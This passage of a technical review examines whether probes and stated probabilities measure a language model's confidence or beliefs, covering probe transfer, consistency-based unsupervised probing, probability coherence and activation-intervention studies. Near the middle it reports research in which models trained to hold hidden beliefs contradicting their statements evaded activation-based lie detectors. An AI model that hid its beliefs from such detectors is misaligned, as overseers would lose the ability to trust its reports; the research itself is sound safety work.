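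A failed transfer can also mean that the information is no longer there for any probe to read. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested this by training a new probe on every reworded version of their datasets. They added typos and stray punctuation, reordered clauses to sound like Yoda, negated the statements, and translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unusual the text had become by its perplexity, which is high when a model gives the tokens low probabilities.

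For Llama 3.1 8B, new probes separated true from false sentences in the original wording with an AUROC of at least 0.96, but their performance fell steadily as perplexity rose. Translation also lowered their performance, even though it didn't raise perplexity. The same decline appeared on questions the model answered correctly in their usual form. Negation did not lower the performance of a small neural network retrained on negated sentences, so when a fixed probe of that kind fails on negation, the problem is probably the probe rather than what the model encodes.

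Haller and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign of brittle knowledge. But if typos make a sentence hard for the model to parse, its confidence should fall, and a probe that still separated true from false as sharply as before would be tracking something other than confidence. To distinguish brittle knowledge from an appropriate drop in confidence, one would need to know whether the model's answers also got worse on the same garbled text.

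A fixed probe can tolerate some noise. *Unsure but Certain* (2026) tested correctness probes on diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in several passes instead of writing it token by token. The same probe kept most of its benefit under keyboard typos and inserted characters, though not reliably under deletions, and a new task still required a new probe.

### Harder statements and different instructions

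Poulis and colleagues also made their statements harder step by step. A probe trained on single facts transferred to negations and to pairs of facts, but not to statements that listed five cities after a claim such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany". Training on an easier counting task, with two cities, didn't help. That probe scored 0.57 on the five-city statements, while a new probe trained on those statements scored 0.82, so the activations contained information that the old probe didn't detect.

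The arithmetic results are harder to interpret. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. But under one of the instructions tested, even a probe trained on the three-operation equations reached only 0.59, so there was little difference between true and false equations for any probe to detect. A model that can't work out (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) without writing out the steps should be unsure whether 13 is the right answer, and a good measure of confidence would then give true and false equations similar scores. The harder statements were also longer, which Poulis and colleagues acknowledge as a possible confound.

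For simple facts, a probe trained with "Is the following correct?" before each statement was almost perpendicular to one trained without it. Given what Ying and colleagues showed about angles, the transfer results matter more. Some probes lost much of their accuracy at certain layers when the question was added. But probes trained on two-operation arithmetic, which transferred weakly to simple facts without the question, averaged 0.96 with it. Perhaps the question makes the model evaluate statements in both subjects in a similar way. Stated confidence also varies with how the model is asked, so the choice of prompt affects both measures.

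### Different models

The same probing method can give different results in different models. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, studied errors on single tokens. The loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Carmichael trained probes to predict this loss, then measured how well their scores correlated with it after controlling for the model's highest token probability and the length of the activation vector.

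Removing those two reduced the probes' original correlation by an average of 60% across 14 models, with a range of 44% to 76%. So a typical probe of this kind mostly duplicates the output probabilities, but the extent varies by model, and probes built in exactly the same way can measure different mixtures of output probability and other information.

The leftover correlation also differed between models. It was 0.263 in Qwen2.5 3B and 0.091 in Llama 3.2 3B, a 2.9-fold gap, and the two ranges didn't overlap when Carmichael retrained the probes from different random starts. Size doesn't explain the gap, since the smaller Llama 3.2 1B reached 0.286. The overall shape of the network doesn't explain it either, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers, number of attention heads and vector length, but scored 0.313 and 0.093.

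That last comparison fits poorly with the paper's title, and Carmichael accepts that training matters as well as architecture. The best-controlled evidence comes from Pythia, a family of models that share their training data and most of their training procedure. Three versions with 24 layers and 16 attention heads had correlations of about 0.10, while six other designs had correlations between 0.21 and 0.38. In one of the low-scoring versions, the correlation fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 later, while the model kept getting better at predicting text. No other Pythia design had 24 layers or 16 heads, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two matters.

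The low figure for Llama 3.2 3B means that a probe adds little to the output probabilities. It doesn't show that the model has less confidence than Qwen, because those probabilities may already contain whatever confidence the model has. Loss on the next token is also not the same as factual correctness. On a set of fluent falsehoods from TruthfulQA, Carmichael's probes had AUROCs of only 0.50 to 0.57.

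### Before and after post-training

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained on four kinds of ordinary true and false statement was worse at detecting sycophantic answers after post-training. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of two Llama models, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions.

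Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions. The study's two main judgements, neither of them about confidence, are whether a human or an AI wrote a text and whether a statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. The table gives results on negated statements for two of the models, converted to AUROC from Laubrock's scale.

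| Negated statements | OLMo 2 7B, base | OLMo 2 7B, fine-tuned | Apertus 1.5 8B, base | Apertus 1.5 8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on negated statements | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe trained on plain statements | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| The model's own answers | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

Probes trained on plain statements clearly measured different things before and after fine-tuning. In the base models, the probe ranked negated statements backwards, which suggests that it was detecting whether the city belongs to the country. After fine-tuning, a probe trained the same way tracked truth, imperfectly in OLMo 2 and almost perfectly in Apertus. Testing only on plain statements would not have revealed this change.

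The other rows distinguish the information in a model's activations from how the model uses it. Before fine-tuning, a probe could read the truth of every negated statement, but Apertus's answers still tended to be reversed. On authorship, post-training instead made the models' answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, although probes and simple word counts both told AI from human texts well. Agreement between a probe and a model's answers can therefore rise or fall between training stages because the answers have changed, even if the probe works as well as before.

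Laubrock also moved authorship probes directly between each base model and its post-trained version. Probes that read the activations at the text itself lost very little, although many were so close to perfect that a small loss would not have shown. Probes that read the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, lost much more in the upper layers. Many confidence probes also read there. Retraining such a probe after an update may restore its accuracy, but it won't show that a score of 0.7 still means what it did before.

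## Do the recovered numbers behave like degrees of belief?

A probe's output lies between 0 and 1 because of the formula that produces it, so that range doesn't show that the output is a degree of belief. If a score of 0.7 for "Idaho" is how strongly a model believes that Idaho is the answer, its scores for the other 49 states should add up to no more than 0.3. The score should also stay about the same when the question is reworded, and the model should behave as if the answer is probably right.

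### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes that a model's internal state is belief-like to the extent that it meets four conditions: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

Accuracy means that the beliefs a researcher decodes are mostly true on questions where the model ought to know the answer. True beliefs would help explain why models perform so well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled facts, which are usually also easy to verify online and believed by most Westerners, so a probe could be tracking truth, online verifiability or common Western opinion. Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the accuracy of such probes fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

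Coherence means that the beliefs fit together. The degrees of belief in a statement and its negation should add up to one, rewording a statement shouldn't change them, and a method that works on two statements should also work on the two joined by "and". Otherwise we couldn't say what the model's view is. But most Westerners' beliefs are also fairly coherent, so coherence can't single out the model's own beliefs.

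Uniformity means that the same decoding works in every subject. The requirement is partly practical, since a probe that works only on cities can't reveal what a model believes about medicine. Uniformity alone isn't enough to show belief, because a model could encode something irrelevant, such as sentence length, the same way everywhere.

Use means that the model relies on the state as a belief to produce its output. This is hard to test because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goal. True beliefs help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two write opposite things. A state can also affect the output without being a belief.

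These four conditions are about belief in statements, but coherence and uniformity apply with little change to a model's confidence in its own answer. Use becomes easier to test, because we know roughly what low confidence should lead to, such as hedging or declining to answer. Accuracy changes most, since a good measure of confidence should also be high when the model is confident but wrong. The conditions don't require the estimate to concern the model's own answer, so a measure of assent to statements could meet all four.

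Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model for practical reasons. Economists measure people's beliefs by offering them bets, but nobody can pay a language model. In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also thought models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. They accept that many accounts of belief don't require an internal representation. Decision theorists, for example, derive a person's beliefs from the pattern of their choices. On the "interpretationist" view, a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well by supposing that it is rational and has that belief.

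### Searching for consistency instead of truth

We can check coherence, unlike accuracy, without knowing the right answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but degrees of belief in "even" and "odd" should still add up to one. Burns and colleagues used this idea to train a probe without labels.

They wrote two versions of each yes–no question, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. From each "Yes" activation they subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they did the same for "No", because otherwise the probe could succeed by reading the last word. They then trained the probe to give scores $p^+$ and $p^-$ to the two versions that make this loss small:

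$$L = \bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two scores add up to one. A probe could meet that condition by giving every statement a score of 0.5, so the second term penalises pairs of scores near 0.5. The loss is 0.01 for scores of 0.9 and 0.1, 0.25 for two scores of 0.5, and 1.45 for two scores of 0.9.

When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy stayed about the same (82.1% before and 83.8% after). This result was especially promising because the probe seemed to detect something that the misleading prompt hadn't changed.

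The loss is poorly suited to measuring degrees of confidence. If a model is completely uncertain whether a statement is true, the right scores are 0.5 and 0.5, but the loss's second term penalises those scores. Even a successful probe would therefore show which answer the model favours, but not reliably how strongly.

A more serious problem is that truth isn't the only thing that flips between the two versions. Like a probe that detects truth, a probe that only checks whether the question contains a digit can give opposite values to the two versions. It gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version if the question has a digit, and the reverse if it doesn't.

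| Question | Right answer | Truth probe (Yes / No) | Digit probe (Yes / No) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | yes | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | no | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | yes | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |

Both probes have a loss of zero on every question. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) proved that the same construction works for any yes–no property of the questions. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, because that depends on which features stand out in the activations.

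Farquhar and colleagues showed that probes trained with the Burns method can track something other than the correct answer. They asked Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, whether film reviews were positive, and added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Many of the probes then sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that these probes may only have detected whether two words in the prompt matched. In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers about companies but left out her answer to the current question. Almost half the probes still predicted what she would say.

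Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, had already found that both this method and Azaria and Mitchell's failed to generalise in very basic ways. They argued that the problem is conceptual and would remain even if models have beliefs.

### Can more consistency fix the problem?

Several later papers build on the idea. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) changes the normalisation step, because removing the difference between "Yes" and "No" may leave something other than knowledge as the most prominent feature. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, propose training on many related statements at once. For example, the scores for "warm and rainy" and "cold and rainy" should add up to the score for "rainy". They measure incoherence as the distance from the scores to the nearest set of numbers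 that obeys the laws of probability. If a statement scores 0.8 and its negation 0.4, the nearest pair that adds up to 1 is 0.7 and 0.3.

More rules would eliminate the digit probe, since whether a sentence contains a digit doesn't follow the logic of "and" and "or". But they wouldn't eliminate a probe that tracks Alice's beliefs, because a model that predicts text well probably represents what various people believe, and a sensible person's beliefs obey the same rules as the model's own.

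Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, use consistency to check the probe, and say that they aren't trying to improve it. They applied the Burns method to 16 models with pairs of opposed statements, one harmful and one safe. One of their measures, the contradiction index, is meant to be high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements. If the safe statement scores $p$, the harmful one scores $q$, and the "No" versions score $1-p$ and $1-q$, the index is

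$$\text{CI} = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

The contradiction index is calculated from a probe's scores for a statement and its negation. Scores of 0.92 and 0.14 give an index of 0.20, while scores of 0.85 and 0.88 give 0.77. In the larger models, replacing "not" with the meaningless "ttt" changed the index by 0.32 on average, so the probes were responding to the negation. But the index doesn't separate contradiction from uncertainty. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 give an index of 0.5, although being unsure about both a statement and its negation isn't contradictory.

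Recent work on lie detection suggests that the problem with Alice also affects other kinds of probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. Many of the eight probes it tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when right and wrong answers came from the same character. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

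Researchers have to decide whose confidence they are measuring. A model playing a conspiracy theorist might give "the moon landing was faked" a high score as the character's belief and a low score as its own, and both beliefs could affect what it writes.

### Do the probabilities that models state fit together?

Researchers can also test the probabilities that a model writes down. These have to obey the negation, product and total-probability rules:

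$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A)$$

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$$

$$P(X) = \sum_z P(z)\,P(X \mid z)$$

By the total-probability rule, the probability of $X$ is its average probability across all the possible situations $z$, weighted by how likely each situation is. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on this rule, asking for each probability in a separate conversation. One item concerns whether a textile plant will close, given reports from newspapers that may be careful or careless. Suppose a model says that one newspaper is careful with probability 0.258, and that the plant will close with probability 0.114 if it is and 0.374 if it isn't. The probability of closure should then be

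$$0.258 \times 0.114 + 0.742 \times 0.374 = 0.307$$

If the model answers 0.40 when asked directly, it violates the rule by about nine percentage points.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent models. Their direct answers differed from the figures implied by their other answers by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points. Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4-Pro had larger inconsistencies that persisted when Potash reworded the questions, so noise doesn't explain them. In every model, less coherent answers tended to be less accurate, though this is partly inevitable because two conflicting answers can't both be right.

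Coherent answers are weak evidence of an underlying belief, because a model can calculate them when asked. All seven models were almost perfectly coherent on the simpler items that stated every probability needed, which shows that they can do the arithmetic.

Incoherent answers don't prove that the underlying beliefs are incoherent either. One item gave the records of 300 batteries from two production lines and asked how likely a battery would be to keep its capacity if someone charged it slowly. DeepSeek's figures for the two lines were correct and implied an answer of 0.605, but its direct answer was 0.6735, exactly the success rate among the batteries that technicians had chosen to charge slowly, most of which came from the better line. DeepSeek seems to have answered a different question, so the mismatch is weak evidence that its beliefs conflict.

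*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) draws a stronger conclusion about incoherence. It tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model using stated confidence, a P(True)-style score and sampling agreement. The model's stated confidences in its different answers to one question should add up to 1, but on average they added up to about 6. A model isn't reporting degrees of belief if it assigns near-certainty to each of six incompatible answers.

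Matta and colleagues' most prominent result comes from two-step questions, with confidence measured by agreement among sampled answers. They compared the model's confidence on the whole question with its confidence on the second step alone, after telling it the answer to the first. The second step alone should be easier, but the model was less confident on it in 31% of cases. They count these cases as violations of the laws of probability.

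A coherent reasoner can also become less confident in its final answer when given the correct first answer, so such a drop doesn't show incoherence. Suppose someone asks who is married to the director of a film. A model assigns 95% probability to the director being Ann and 99% to Ann being married to Ben, so it assigns about 94% to "Ben". It is then told that the director is Carla, whose husband it can only guess, and its confidence drops to 20%. The model was wrong about the director, but its probabilities were consistent throughout. The product-rule test in the same paper has the same flaw, since it counts only the probability of reaching the final answer through the correct first answer, while the total-probability rule sums over all possible first answers.

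Chance will also produce some of the reversals. With sixteen samples, an agreement of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, so if the model is equally confident in two statements, their measured agreements will often come out in the wrong order. Matta and colleagues say that we can attribute a violation to the model's beliefs only if the measure is stable under rewording, but sampling agreement changed by 0.163 on average between two wordings of the same fact.

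Both studies tested only outputs. If a model's stated probabilities violate these rules, we shouldn't treat them as degrees of belief, but the model could still contain a coherent estimate that it reports badly. If the stated probabilities obey the rules, the model might have a coherent estimate or might be good at calculating one when asked. To test internal states, researchers would have to apply the same rules to scores read from activations, as Burns and colleagues did with negation.

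### One number behind sixteen responses

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) allow for reports that are noisy or on the wrong scale. They ask whether one number per case, which they interpret as a degree of belief, can predict how a model responds to many different prompts about that case.

The study tested nine models in three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. Each domain had 500 cases, and each case had 16 prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a rating or a range. The other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

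Twelve of the decisions came in matched sets of three. One prompt might tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%. Another offers a bet that gains four points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. The third states that missing a case is four times as bad as an unnecessary test. Someone who maximises expected payoff would choose the same way in all three.

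Let $z$ be the model's degree of belief that the event is true. Smolin and Wilder assume that the probability of saying yes to decision $j$ rises with $z$:

$$\text{logit}\,P(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \beta_j\,\bigl[\text{logit}(z) - \text{logit}(\tau_j)\bigr], \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $\tau_j$ is the level of belief at which the model says yes half the time, and $\beta_j$ is how sharply its behaviour changes around that level. With $\tau_j = 0.2$ and $\beta_j = 4$, a model would recommend screening about 90% of the time when $z$ is 0.3 and about 4% of the time when $z$ is 0.1. The formula for the stated probability assumes that this probability equals $z$ on average, which fixes the scale of $z$.

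Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves from one set of cases. Since $z$ is unobserved, they inferred it for each new case from some of the responses and used it to predict the others. For example, they predicted the thirteen decisions from the three likelihood reports, and then the reports from the decisions.

The predictions worked well for the most capable models. They put pairs of cases with different responses in the right order 80–95% of the time and explained 60–90% of the variation in responses. Weaker models were much less predictable. Using two numbers per case instead of one, or fitting more flexible curves, made almost no difference. For the best models, curves fitted to two of the domains also predicted decisions in the third.

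A model's stated probability was often a good measure of $z$. Smolin and Wilder predicted each of the other fifteen responses in two ways, from the stated probability alone and from all the remaining responses. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the above-chance predictive performance that all the remaining responses gave together. For example, if all the remaining responses order 90% of pairs correctly and the stated probability orders 87%, where chance is 50%, the stated probability gives 0.37 / 0.40, or about 93%, of that performance. The small Qwen models in Ghosh and colleagues' audit did much worse, and their stated confidence often conflicted with their choice to answer or pass. But twelve of Smolin and Wilder's fifteen other prompts spelled out a threshold, betting odds or costs, so most of them called for much the same estimate.

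Weaker models' responses could seem to conflict while still following a shared number. These models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to act on the equivalent threshold. The two decisions alone would look incoherent, but the difference could also come from a single degree of belief and a reluctance to bet. The strongest model showed little of this difference.

### A quantity in the model or a summary of its behaviour?

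For an interpretationist, results like these come close to showing that the best models have beliefs. Smolin and Wilder claim only that the concept of belief is useful for describing and predicting behaviour, and leave open whether belief requires a particular kind of internal state. The estimate claim does require such a state, so a good fit isn't enough to establish it. Psychologists face the same choice over whether to treat a construct as a real cause of test scores or as a summary of them.

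One number can fit sixteen responses even if no single quantity produces them. If sixteen separate spreadsheets each calculated a patient's risk of kidney disease from the same age, blood pressure and medical history, their outputs would rise and fall together. A single $z$ per patient would predict them well, even though the spreadsheets share no cells. A model could likewise calculate the risk anew for each prompt.

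Smolin and Wilder have some evidence that a model's answers depend on more than the facts of the case. They had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers to a single case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers that followed the same reasoning also predicted one another better than answers that followed different reasoning. The facts were identical, so something that arose during the reasoning must have made the difference.

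That something could be the written reasoning. If it ends with the conclusion that the patient is low-risk, every later response can draw on that conclusion even if the activations hold no lasting estimate. The sixteen main prompts also instructed the model to reason before answering, so it could write down a rough probability each time and apply the threshold or the odds to it.

These results also concern belief about an event, such as whether a patient has kidney disease, not confidence in an answer the model has given.

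If one internal quantity underlies all sixteen responses, changing it should shift each of them by the amount the fitted curves predict. If each response came from a separate calculation, there would be no common quantity to change. Smolin and Wilder couldn't run this test because they worked only with outputs.

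## How does a model arrive at the confidence it states?

Smolin and Wilder worked only with outputs. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, researchers at Google DeepMind altered a model's activations to study when it computes the confidence it states and what information it uses to do so.

The main experiments test Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers, on trivia questions. Gemma first answers each question. A new prompt then gives it the question, its answer, a line break, and instructions to choose one of ten confidence labels from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ends with "Confidence:". Each label begins with a different token, so the next token Gemma produces shows which label it has chosen.

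Most of the evidence concerns two positions in this prompt, the newline right after the answer and the colon at the end. A model's activations at any position depend only on the text up to that point. At the newline, Gemma has processed the question and the answer but not the instructions to rate its confidence.

The just-in-time hypothesis is that Gemma computes its confidence only at the end, after the request for it. The cached-retrieval hypothesis is that Gemma evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the newline, and retrieves it at the colon.

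### First-order and second-order confidence

The question of what goes into confidence comes from research on human decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, imagine someone judging whether an object is moving left ($d=-1$) or right ($d=1$). She receives a noisy signal $X_{\text{act}}$ centred on $d$ and chooses "right" if it is positive. Her confidence $z$ is the probability that her choice $a$ is correct, given the choice and a signal $X_{\text{conf}}$:

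$$z = P(a = d \mid X_{\text{conf}},\, a)$$

In a first-order model, the two signals are the same. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the signal is 0.5, she chooses "right" with confidence 0.73. If the signal had favoured left, she would have chosen "left", so her confidence in her choice can never fall below 0.5, and she can't conclude that she has probably made a mistake.

In a second-order model, the signals are distinct but related:

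$$\begin{bmatrix} X_{\text{act}} \\ X_{\text{conf}} \end{bmatrix} \sim N(d, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{bmatrix} \sigma_{\text{act}}^2 & \rho\,\sigma_{\text{act}}\sigma_{\text{conf}} \\ \rho\,\sigma_{\text{act}}\sigma_{\text{conf}} & \sigma_{\text{conf}}^2 \end{bmatrix}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the noise in the two signals. Suppose the noise in each has a standard deviation of 1 and $\rho$ is 0. If she has chosen "right" and $X_{\text{conf}}$ is −1.5, her confidence in her choice is 0.21, so she detects a probable error. If $X_{\text{conf}}$ is 0, it favours neither side, but her confidence is still 0.84, because her choice is itself evidence and she chooses correctly 84% of the time. With $\rho = 1$ and equal noise, the model becomes first-order again.

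For a language model, the obvious first-order signal is answer probability. This signal can reveal a likely error when a question has many possible answers. A model that gives Idaho a probability of 0.3 and every other state less will answer "Idaho", even though 0.3 implies that the answer is probably wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, a follow-up from the same group, argues that a first-order system can't detect its own errors because it always picks the answer it finds most probable, but that holds for two options and not for fifty. To show that a model's confidence is second-order, researchers have to show that it uses information that isn't in the answer probability.

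Fleming and Daw's second-order model also predicts that people's confidence ratings separate their right and wrong choices better when given after choosing than before. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* found this pattern in models' stated confidence, though the improvement was usually modest and was largest in mathematics. When it gave the later rating, the model had already worked through the problem, so the new evidence from that work explains the improvement at least as well as a second-order signal does.

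### Steering, patching and ablation

To build a steering vector, the DeepMind researchers averaged Gemma's activations over 25 answers it had labelled "Almost certain" and subtracted the average over 25 it had labelled "No chance". All 50 answers were correct, so the vector can't just be the difference between right and wrong answers. They scaled the vector to 3% of the activations' usual length, multiplied it by 2 or 5, and added it to the activations at one position and layer while Gemma rated other answers.

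Both hypotheses predict that steering at the final colon will change the rating. Only cached retrieval predicts that steering at the newline will also change it, and in earlier layers than at the colon. As cached retrieval predicts, steering at the newline raised or lowered the ratings most at layers 21 to 25, while steering at the colon worked best at layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the main control position, the token right after the newline. It also had no effect at an earlier colon in the instructions or at the colon just before the answer.

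Strong steering can disrupt a model generally. The study reports that all its interventions stayed within the natural variation of the activations, but by its own figures the stronger steering fell slightly outside the middle 90% of that variation. Still, steering moved activations at the control position about as far without affecting the ratings, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect on ratings.

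Patching tests whether a position carries enough information to restore a behaviour. The researchers took 200 high-confidence answers and replaced the initial vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions. Gemma's ratings fell to the lowest label. They then put back the original activations at one position and layer, leaving everything else corrupted, and measured

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

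Patching the newline at layer 25 recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% at the control position. A recovery of 24.3% would bring a rating that had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 back up to about 0.27.

The contrast with the control is good evidence that the newline contributes, but patching it restores only a quarter of the effect. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), patching may restore only part of a behaviour because the restored activations clash with the corrupted text around them, several circuits do the same job, or the information is spread over many activations. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that results can depend on how researchers corrupt the input and measure recovery.

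Patching also can't distinguish between the two hypotheses. The newline might hold a summary of the answer itself, from which Gemma later computes its confidence. Restoring that summary would then restore some of the confidence.

The researchers used ablation to test whether the newline position is necessary for the confidence ratings. They replaced the newline's activations with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which removed question-specific information. This partly disrupted the ratings, while the same change at the control position had no effect.

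The follow-up study found that Gemma does not need the newline for a closely related task, saying whether its own answers are correct. After corrupting the answers, the researchers recovered about 74% of Gemma's ability to tell right from wrong by patching the newline. But ablating only the newline, with the answers intact, had no effect at any layer. Ablating the last token of the answer did serious damage, and ablating both did even more in some middle layers. The newline therefore seems to hold a partial copy of information that the last answer token also holds. The researchers concentrate on the newline because the last answer token is part of the answer, so intervening there changes both the answer and any evaluation of it.

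### Swapping activations between questions

The swap experiment tests whether the newline holds only the content of the answer. The researchers copied newline activations from one question (the donor) into another (the recipient). They paired each recipient with one donor with high stated confidence and one with low, and matched donors to recipients on question and answer length.

Replacing the newline's activations in a high-confidence answer with those from a low-confidence answer lowered Gemma's confidence rating, and the reverse swap raised it. The shifts were larger than in swaps between questions with similar confidence, and swaps at the control position had no such effect. These results are expected if the newline holds a confidence signal. If it held only content, any swap would introduce foreign content, and the disruption shouldn't depend on the other answer's confidence.

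This is the study's best evidence, because it shows that something at the newline has the same meaning across unrelated questions. It rules out content specific to one question, such as "the answer is Idaho". But low-confidence donors probably also had more obscure subjects and worse answers than high-confidence donors. A signal for "unfamiliar subject" would transfer between questions just as well and lower the rating too. Testing donors that are similar in familiarity and difficulty but different in stated confidence would separate these explanations.

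### Blocking attention

The researchers tested which route information takes from earlier positions to later ones by setting the attention between two positions to zero. They used both the long prompt, which has ten labels, and a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9 and has few tokens between the newline and the colon.

| Prompt | Attention blocked | Share of ratings whose first token changed |
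|---|---|---|
| Short | Final colon to question and answer | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon to the token after the newline (control) | about 10% |
| Short | Final colon to newline | about 21% |
| Short | Newline to answer | about 20% |
| Long | Final colon to newline | no more than the control |
| Long | All later tokens to newline | 20% |
| Long | All later tokens to answer | 70% |
| Long | All later tokens except the newline to answer | 40% |

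Under the just-in-time hypothesis, the colon should need to attend to the question and answer. Blocking that attention had no more effect than the control, whereas blocking the colon's attention to the newline had a larger effect. In the short prompt, the newline's attention to the answer also mattered at earlier layers (22 to 28) than the colon's attention to the newline (30 to 36), the order cached retrieval predicts.

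The effect is small, though. The first token changed in about 21% of the ratings when the colon could not attend to the newline, compared with about 10% in the control. In the long prompt, blocking this direct route had no effect, perhaps because the information can pass through the hundred or more tokens in between.

With the long prompt, 40% of the ratings still changed when the newline was the only later token that could draw directly on the answer. Other tokens in the instructions must therefore draw on it too. They might retrieve an evaluation already stored at the last answer token, or they might help compute part of the confidence after the request for it. The researchers call cached retrieval the dominant pathway but not the only one. The experiments establish that it exists, but "dominant" is harder to justify from these numbers.

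### Decodable but without effect

The researchers also tested whether stated confidence just reflects the probability the model assigns to its answer. They summarised the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens by their mean, minimum, maximum and variance, and by the values for the first and last tokens. Together, these measures explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence. Adding Gemma's activations at the newline explained a further 38%.

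They interpret the extra 38% as a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But some of it could reflect the topic, if Gemma tends to give history answers higher ratings. The six measures also represent only a weak version of the first-order account, because they cover a single wording of the answer. Agreement across sampled answers would have been a fairer comparison. The result shows that stated confidence isn't a simple readout of token probabilities, but it doesn't show that the rest is self-evaluation.

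The follow-up study has somewhat better evidence of a separate signal. Among Gemma's wrong answers, average token probability didn't predict which ones Gemma would later reject (AUROC 0.481), but stated confidence did (0.737). A probe at the newline reached 0.958. However, stated confidence and the later verdict are both judgements Gemma makes after reading the answer, so the link between them could reflect a shared bias as well as an ability to detect errors.

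Probes could also predict stated confidence from positions where interventions had no effect on it, including the token after the newline. At the colon before the answer, a probe explained about 20% of the variance in stated confidence, but steering, patching and ablation there did not change it. The follow-up study likewise found positions where a probe could predict Gemma's verdicts but patching did not restore them.

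A probe trained only at the token after the newline could predict Gemma's ratings, but the interventions suggest that Gemma does not use the signal there to produce them. Most of the probes described so far were reported without any intervention at the position they read, so their results can support the claim that a signal is predictive, but not that the model uses it. It is also risky to conclude that a model does not use the signal at a position because ablating it has no effect, since another position may hold a copy.

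### Other models and prompts

The main pattern, with effects at the newline and none at the control position, also appeared when Gemma rated its confidence from 0 to 100 and when it answered mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It appeared in Qwen2.5 7B too, although steering had a weaker effect in that model.

Results were more mixed for Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers. Patching and swaps worked at the newline, but ablation had no effect. Probes could read the model's stated confidence from its written reasoning, and did so better towards the end, so the researchers suggest that the reasoning acts as a backup. That explanation is plausible, but it makes the newline less important in the kind of model people now use most for hard problems. Magistral also labelled about 92% of its answers "Almost certain", which left few low-confidence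 cases to study.

### Confidence, answer quality or a prepared report?

The stored signal could be an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right, or an impression of answer quality regardless of whose answer it is. In the experiments, Gemma was given its answer in a new prompt instead of generating it there, so it may have been judging the text it was given. In the follow-up study, Gemma detected wrong answers it hadn't given more easily than its own mistakes. A general ability to judge answers, combined with a bias towards its own, would explain this.

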